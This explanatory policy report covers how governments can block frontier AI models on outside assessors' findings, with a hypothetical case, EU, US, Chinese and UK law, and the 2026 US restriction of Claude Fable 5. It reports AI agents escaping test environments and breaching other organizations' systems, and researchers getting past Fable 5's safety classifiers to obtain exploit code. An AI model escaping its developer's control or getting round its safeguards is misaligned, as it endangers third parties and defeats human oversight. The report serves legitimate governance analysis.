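# Blocking AI models on the basis of outside risk assessments: assessors, evidence and appeals

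## What does it mean to block an AI model on an outside assessor's finding?

To block an AI model is to legally order its developer to withhold, withdraw, restrict or stop using it. Several governments have this power or are considering it. Under some of the proposals, the official who signs the order would rely on the written conclusions of an outside assessor, such as a testing institute or an auditing firm. Older industries have comparable arrangements. American drug makers have needed approval before sale since the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, when a poisonous medicine killed over 100 people, and aircraft have needed some form of certification since 1926. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recounts both histories in arguing for outside audits of AI companies. Such audits are newer in AI and mostly voluntary, although in June 2026 the US government restricted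 Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had already released, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### One model, from access to appeal

Suppose a company called Northwick has trained a model called Lantern and plans to sell access to it in six weeks. Northwick's engineers already use it to write code. An outside testing body asks to examine it. Today the developer mostly decides how much such a body may see. Northwick could offer the chat window that customers will get, or a version without the safety filters, along with internal test records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers.

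A statute can require a company to give an outside assessor access. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that had not become law by December 2026, the largest developers would have to give an assessor access to whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The assessor would have to report any material limit on that access.

The testing takes three weeks. The assessor decides what to try and how hard to try, unless its contract with Northwick already fixes the scope. Its specialists have Lantern attack the control network of a simulated water utility. Lantern completes the attack in 9 of 20 attempts with the filters off and in 3 of 20 with them on.

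To get from these counts to a conclusion about risk, the assessor must decide whether real attackers would get as far, whether Northwick's monitoring would catch them, and whether the public should have to bear the remaining risk. It decides that the risk is too high and drafts its reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance at this point to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusion. Northwick shows that one of the three successes depended on a network setting that no utility uses. The assessor removes that success from its count and keeps its conclusion.

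The assessor also decides how urgent the problem is. For ordinary shortcomings, the FRONTIER Act would give the developer 14 days to describe its remedies and the assessor another seven to judge them. If the assessor determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Lantern's assessor makes that determination and refers the matter to the Secretary.

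Now a person with public authority decides whether to act. Here it is a cabinet secretary, who is free to reject the finding; in other systems it might be a minister, the head of a regulator or a judge. She could let selected customers keep using Lantern, or permit its release once Northwick adds a missing safeguard. She suspends all release to outsiders but lets the engineers continue their work. Northwick complies, and also withdraws a smaller, cheaper version built from the same model, because under the FRONTIER Act an order covers modified versions unless it provides otherwise.

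Northwick still believes that the assessor overrated the attack. Under the bill, it would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary, or a hearing officer she chose, would have 30 days to hold it and rule. If she then issued a longer order, Northwick could challenge it in a federal district court and then in an appeals court. Suing would not by itself put Lantern back on sale.

### What the words cover

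Lantern is a **frontier model**, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes 10²⁵, but only for companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use performance, and include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Performance is closer to what makes a model dangerous, but an official can count operations before anyone has tested the model. Anthropic concedes, however, that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power.

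**Deployment** means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. **Internal use** is the developer's own use of the model, whether or not it later deploys the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so Northwick did not deploy Lantern by giving it to the testers.

The distinction can decide whether a law applies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

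An **assessor** is any person or body other than the developer that judges a model's risk or the developer's safeguards. The term includes private evaluators and auditors, as well as two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (**CAISI**), which is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (**UK AISI**). Both government bodies test models under voluntary agreements with developers. An **independent verification organization** (IVO) is the FRONTIER Act's term for a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

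A **finding** is an assessor's or official's recorded conclusion about a model's risk, with the reasons for it. A **block** is a legally binding order that prevents, suspends, restricts or reverses a model's deployment or internal use. It may begin as a **provisional order**, a short emergency measure based on a preliminary judgment, and continue as a **final order** once the official has made a full finding.

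**Catastrophic risk** has a narrower meaning in the US proposals than in ordinary speech. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon in ways not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that misinformed millions of people about their taxes would fall outside the definition, however much money they lost.

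### Testing, auditing and judging acceptability

People often call all outside scrutiny of AI "auditing" or "testing", which makes it harder to see what a block requires. The water-utility exercise was a capability test, which measured what Lantern could do under certain conditions. A competent second team could repeat it.

A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its own safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo one every year, and the auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with the plan it published. Suppose Northwick's plan promised only a cyberattack test before any release, and Northwick ran the test. It would pass the audit whatever the test showed. A company with a stricter plan could fail for skipping a step, even if its model was harmless.

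Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is harder, because measurement cannot settle it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO must ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That requires estimating the benefits, and a specialist in cyberattacks or pathogens has no special authority on those. Anthropic's framework leaves benefits out, and its standard is whether models pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" with their safeguards running. Two careful assessors could agree on all of Lantern's test results and still reach opposite answers because they applied different standards.

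A block on grounds of risk needs this last kind of judgment, which existing assessments provide least. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments concentrated on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and covered comparatively little about safeguards or how companies manage risk. Blocks on procedural grounds would require less from an assessor. Anthropic's framework would also let an agency act if a developer had not published its required reports, or if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.

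### Three designs

Any law of this kind has to set a model's status before anyone has decided whether to block it. The three basic designs distribute the burdens of waiting and uncertainty differently.

| Design | Status before a decision | Who bears the delay | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release without approval | Off the market | The developer, and customers who would have benefited | The developer, who must show that the model is safe enough |
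| Release unless an official stops it | On the market | The public until the order, the developer after it | The official, who needs grounds to act |
| Release unless a court stops it | On the market | The public, for as long as the case lasts | The government, which must persuade a judge |

Drug approval is an example of the first design. Its obvious weakness is that a slow or understaffed assessor can keep a product off the market simply by not finishing its review. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November 2026, would set a deadline to prevent this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access before release, and the agency would have 30 days for its review and could possibly take 30 more. Release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations,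 but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from delay but exposes the public to the risk of an unfinished review. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides only for voluntary access and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Approval in advance is also an awkward fit for AI systems, because developers change them constantly, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A regulator would have to say which updates need a new approval, and if it exempted many of them, the first approval would lose much of its meaning.

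The FRONTIER Act follows the second design, as does Lieu's bill, under which the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Anthropic's framework includes versions of both the second and the third. Under the second, an agency could itself forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under the third, it would have to sue for those remedies. A compromise for imminent dangers lets the agency act at once, but its order expires after a set period unless a court upholds it. Quartz described the framework as a call for government authority to block dangerous models. The framework does lean that way, but Anthropic recommends no single design and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter one.

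The designs also differ in how much the assessor's finding counts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a referral does not oblige the Secretary to act, and she may issue an order without one. One of Anthropic's optional safeguards would let the agency act on substantive grounds only if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant danger, and not on the agency's own view of the risk. An assessor could then prevent a block by staying silent, which would give a private firm a good deal of power.

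The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's approach with a proposal that OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment. The evaluator cannot block deployment in Anthropic's framework either, but unlike OpenAI's proposal, the framework allows an agency or a court to do so.

### Proof and review

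Two legal concepts determine how a disputed finding is handled. The **standard of proof** is how convincing the evidence must be before the first decision-maker may act. Someone who smells gas leaves the house at once, on a suspicion that may well be wrong, but would need much stronger evidence to win damages from the plumber. People reasonably demand more evidence for the verdict because a wrong one would do the plumber serious harm, while leaving the house needlessly means only half an hour in the street.

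The **standard of review** is how closely a court examines an agency's decision. In football, for example, a video official steps in on a referee's penalty decision only for a clear and obvious error, so the official may think it was no penalty and still let the decision stand.

In Northwick's hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports her order, but the FRONTIER Act does not define that phrase. The district court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought two successful attacks in a simulation were weak grounds for keeping a product off the market could therefore ask only whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given rational reasons. When the standard of proof is easy to meet and the standard of review is deferential, the first official's judgment is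 close to final. Tightening both standards would protect Northwick better, but it would also keep a dangerous model on sale for longer if the assessor turned out to be right.

### Few assessors, and most of them dependent

All of this assumes an assessor who is competent and free to report bad news, and such people are scarce. Hatheway (2026) writes in an opinion article, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Those outside the companies still depend on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, receives early access from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from the developers it works with. CAISI can test only what developers agree to show it.

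A **conflict of interest** is a financial, career or institutional stake that could bias a finding. Lantern's assessor has one even if Northwick pays it nothing, because it will want access to Northwick's next model. An assessor that relies on government money or contracts may likewise hesitate to clear a model that the government wants stopped. Dependent assessors can still do useful work. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by UK AISI and CAISI that exposed problems, which developers then fixed before release. But fixing a problem before release is a small burden for a company, so cooperation in those cases is weak evidence of how either party would behave if the finding could take a product off the market.

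People disagree about who should fill the gap. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Brundage and colleagues say that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and they favor private auditors under public supervision. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, and so have a stake in that answer. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. To allow for this shortage, the FRONTIER Act would delay the duty to hire an IVO until at least a year after the Commerce Department has licensed the first one able to take on a client.

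## Which governments can already stop a model?

By December 2026, the European Union and China had laws that let officials keep a frontier model off the market because of its risk. The US government had no such statute, although in June it restricted Claude Fable 5 with export controls, which Congress designed for other purposes. The British government had no such power. Officials who can act do not need an outside assessor's finding first.

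### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Developers need no permission to release a model, so it stays on the market unless the Commission acts. The heaviest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, is in this class. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

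Suppose Northwick sells Lantern in Europe, and independent scientists there come to share the first assessor's worry about water utilities. Some of them may sit on the Act's scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 outside experts for two-year terms, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* explains that members may not work for a model developer or have a contract with one during their term, and that the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

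Under *Article 90* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the Union as a whole or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

The panel needs only a suspicion to issue a qualified alert, which is a low standard of proof, but getting enough votes may be harder than finding the evidence. The Commission's rules for the panel, in *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a simple majority of the members, or 31 people on a full panel. The Commission then decides whether to investigate. It may also investigate without an alert, so a developer can still face an investigation if the panel hesitates.

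The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate Lantern if Northwick's documents do not settle whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, from the panel or elsewhere, and they must meet the panel's criteria for expertise and independence. The Commission can demand access through an API, the programming interface that business customers use, or by other technical means, including the source code. Northwick can be fined if it refuses. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable right.

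Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to stop a model. The Commission may request that a developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request that the developer meet its ordinary duties, such as keeping documentation, or reduce a systemic risk.

The Commission can request risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, and the measure need only be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation to make Northwick add a safeguard, but not to take Lantern off the market. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher step, but none has yet had to decide the question.

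The word "request" is also misleading, because a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu). On a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company that kept selling its model after reading the Commission's letter would struggle to argue that its failure to comply was accidental.

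Northwick might well never receive such a letter. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and if Northwick offers to reduce the risk, the European Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. The Commission calls informal compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" in its guidance on the new powers. A settlement could put a safeguard in place much sooner than a contested recall would, though outsiders might never learn how strong the evidence was.

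### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

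It is debatable how far the letters bound their recipients. They were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes. EU competition law has the same two types, and under it a company may decline to answer a simple request without penalty but may not answer falsely. The AI Act's article on fines, however, covers any failure to comply with a request for information, so a company that ignored its letter would have risked a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had also said that requests would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

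The letters did ask about outside assessors. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how companies had used external experts to test their models, and she called such testing an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate and adversarially test them without saying that outsiders must do it. The expectation of outside testing comes from a code of practice that most of the relevant developers have signed. The code excuses a developer that looks for a qualified independent evaluator and cannot find one, which could well happen while evaluators are so scarce.

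Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

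Virkkunen called the scientific panel together on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office then acted on the panel's advice and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The panel therefore influenced a case, but it seems to have done so through ordinary advice rather than a qualified alert. It met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

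Both companies received more questions on 6 November, including how many incidents had happened and which had happened in Europe. The companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Any expert the Commission appointed under Article 92 would therefore need to look well beyond the incident reports.

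In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By the spokesperson's account, the Commission had not yet evaluated either company's models under Article 92 or asked for any measure under Article 93.

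If it does go further, it will face an objection about scope. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the escapes began in tests, so some legal experts conclude that the Act does not cover them. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

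The official's argument is attractive when a model has already attacked somebody, but it is less useful when an assessor thinks that a model in internal use might escape. The measures also fit internal use badly, because a developer cannot withdraw or recall a model that it has never put on the market.

The Commission may also struggle to handle several disputed evaluations at once. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and the office has to supervise dozens of companies. It can hire outside experts, but its own staff would still have to judge and defend the experts' conclusions.

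In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent provisional order against OpenAI over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The case shows that a regulator can get a popular model switched off quickly. It provides little evidence about how regulators would handle catastrophic risk, because the authority was enforcing privacy law and did not need to judge how much destruction the model could help someone cause.

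### California and New York

The American state laws place more requirements on developers than on assessors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give any official the power to halt a release on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

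The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The replacement, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole 2025 article and contains no such ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

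The dropped ban would have given the state a legal ground for objecting to a release because of what the model could do. It would not have set up a system of outside assessment, because the developer would have judged first whether a risk was unreasonable and the state would have had to contest that judgment. Under the replacement, Northwick mainly risks penalties for failing to publish the right documents, making a misleading statement, reporting an incident late or breaking its own framework. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is always less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

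One sentence in the new RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A company with a dangerous model could easily meet this requirement, because the statement gives the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts but doesn't cover the model's risks. If a company fails to file one, the office may fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing.

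In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks a Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab objects that a developer can satisfy the law by hiring either a rigorous evaluator or a careless consultant. She also argues that the law rewards companies for promising little in their frameworks. The law's text supports both criticisms. She wants New York to accredit assessors and require them to judge whether a framework is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it. Assessors would also test the safeguards and repeat the company's capability tests, and no confidentiality agreement could keep their findings from the regulator. Even under her proposal, the state could not block a model because of a bad finding.

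New York's RAISE Act could still help another government body block a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state may share both with other government bodies. A federal official with the power to block models could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model before an outside assessor had seen it. The summaries would be the developer's own account, though, so the official would need some way to check them.

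In June 2026, California State Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they were amending two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). They proposed safety standards for third-party assessments and, in Bauer-Kahan's words, a system of "independent, verified auditors". This would address one of Schwab's complaints, that nothing separates a competent assessor from a bad one. In the announcement, they did not propose letting an auditor's finding stop a release.

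### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

At the federal level, most outside assessment depends on the developer's consent. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 only invites developers to share models before release. If Northwick accepted and government testers repeated the attack on the water utility, they could tell Northwick and the White House, but the order would not oblige Northwick to delay Lantern.

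CAISI's testing agreements also do not give it the authority to forbid a release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of them in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements let government specialists examine some models before public release, which is valuable if the developer wants to find its mistakes.

The newest arrangement adds an external auditor but gives the US government no power to order a company to withdraw a model. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Under the accord, the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An auditor who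 found that a company had ignored its own controls could embarrass the company and perhaps alarm its board.

An official who wants to stop a model has to look for legal authority elsewhere. The Fable restriction showed that the government could find some in export-control law and act without a statute on AI risk or a licensed body of assessors.

Voluntary testing has led developers to fix faults. But it gives the least protection when a company disagrees with the tester and a competitor is about to release a model, because the company can withdraw its consent or release its own model anyway.

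### China's assessment before public release

China comes closest to requiring approval in advance. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The process is officially a filing, not a license, but in practice providers submit the assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch.

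China's 2018 rules on security assessments of internet services let a provider do the assessment itself or hire a third party, and a technical document on generative AI that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 allowed the same choice. Officials also try out the model. China therefore has strong control over models before release but doesn't require an assessment by a private assessor independent of the developer. Any independent check comes from the regulator, a political body with its own interests in what chatbots output.

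Those interests shaped the tests. The 2024 document, which a national standard has since replaced, required assessors to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and check that at least 90 percent of the model's answers were acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content was material contrary to "core socialist values", and others included discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. An assessor could follow such a procedure carefully and learn almost nothing about whether Lantern could disable a water utility.

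The Cyberspace Administration of China uses this power regularly. By its count, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024. It publishes the names of services that complete the process but not of those it turns away, so outsiders cannot tell how often an assessment has led to a refusal. The regulator can also have a service suspended after launch if the provider seriously breaks the rules. The 2023 measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so, like the EU's measures, they do not cover most internal use.

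### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has some of the most experienced government testers, but no statute lets a minister or regulator block a frontier model because of its catastrophic risk. If UK AISI concluded that Lantern was too dangerous to sell, it could warn ministers and urge Northwick to wait.

A British law on frontier AI did not look imminent in late 2026. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no such bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, but the government is free to reject the committee's recommendations.

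The table is current as of early December 2026. "Binding" refers to the power to stop a model or, where no such power exists, to the developer's duty.

| Place | Who decides on a block | Who assesses | Binding or voluntary | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | The AI Office or independent experts whom the Commission appoints | Binding | Information requests only; no known restriction or recall under the AI Act |
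| California, SB 53 | Nobody; the developer decides on release | Anyone the developer chooses, or no outsider | Disclosure binding, outside assessment voluntary | No power to block |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody, on grounds of risk | Anyone the developer chooses, or no outsider | Disclosure binding, outside assessment voluntary | In force from 1 January 2027; no power to block for risk |
| US, June order and CAISI agreements | Nobody; the developer decides on release | CAISI and other government testers | Voluntary | Testing only |
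| US, White House accord | Nobody; the developer decides on release | An external auditor | Voluntary | No power to block |
| US, export controls | The federal government | No outside assessor required | Binding | Yes, on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | The provider or a third party it hires, with checks by officials | Binding | Yes, routinely before public release |
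| United Kingdom | Nobody; the developer decides on release | UK AISI | Voluntary | Testing only |

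## What happened when the US government cut off Claude Fable 5?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, without a government license. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. It couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It is the closest real case to that of Northwick and Lantern, although Anthropic had few of Northwick's protections.

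### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that look like hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got only slightly past them would, in theory, still get nothing dangerous.

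The US government, UK AISI and several private organizations were among the outsiders who tested these safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Together, the testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours on the work. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards that opens up a wide range of forbidden uses. Anthropic had also told the government about the launch several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

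Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios reported that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior Trump administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and the following morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today describes three calls with about six senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and not a serious threat. Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision.

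Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm and required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited his legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Anthropic said that evening that it had received only "verbal evidence" from the government and disagreed, but was complying.

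### Why an order about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

Export controls limit what people may send out of the United States, usually for national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers them through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which includes technical information. They also cover some transfers that don't cross a border. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's home country.

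These rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organization incorporated outside the US. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco would therefore need a license to use Fable 5 if she had a work visa, but not if she had a green card. Anthropic would have had to immediately determine who was a foreign person among what it described as hundreds of millions of people. Many people also use a model through another company's software, so Anthropic may never deal with them directly.

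The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that excluding them could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that UK AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models. The order therefore stopped an evaluation by a body with far more experience of judging frontier models than the outside tester whose work had prompted it.

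### What the law required

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the bureau sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and the bureau does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications but need not sign off on these letters (S&P Global, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency hearings and court review of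 agency decisions. Anthropic therefore had no statutory right to a hearing before the order took effect.

The legal grounds Lutnick cited for the order fit it badly. One was a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered foreigners of every nationality and that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other was a provision allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said this provision requires.

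Even if the danger had been perfectly documented, it would still have been unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model. Fable 5's users never receive its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. Harvard Law Review notes that the bureau has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and that in 2016 it said potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

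The government could answer that a competitor with enough of the model's replies can train a copy of it, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk. A determined engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

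Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That would justify restricting those answers, but most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with cyberattacks. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

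*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the broader case for the order, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. This explains why lawmakers might want such a power, but it doesn't show that they have granted it. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. Rozenshtein observes that the House evidently thought the bill necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered such access.

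Legion LegalTech, a San Jose customer of Anthropic whose developers include Canadians working in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside. It claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed.

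### How serious was the bypass?

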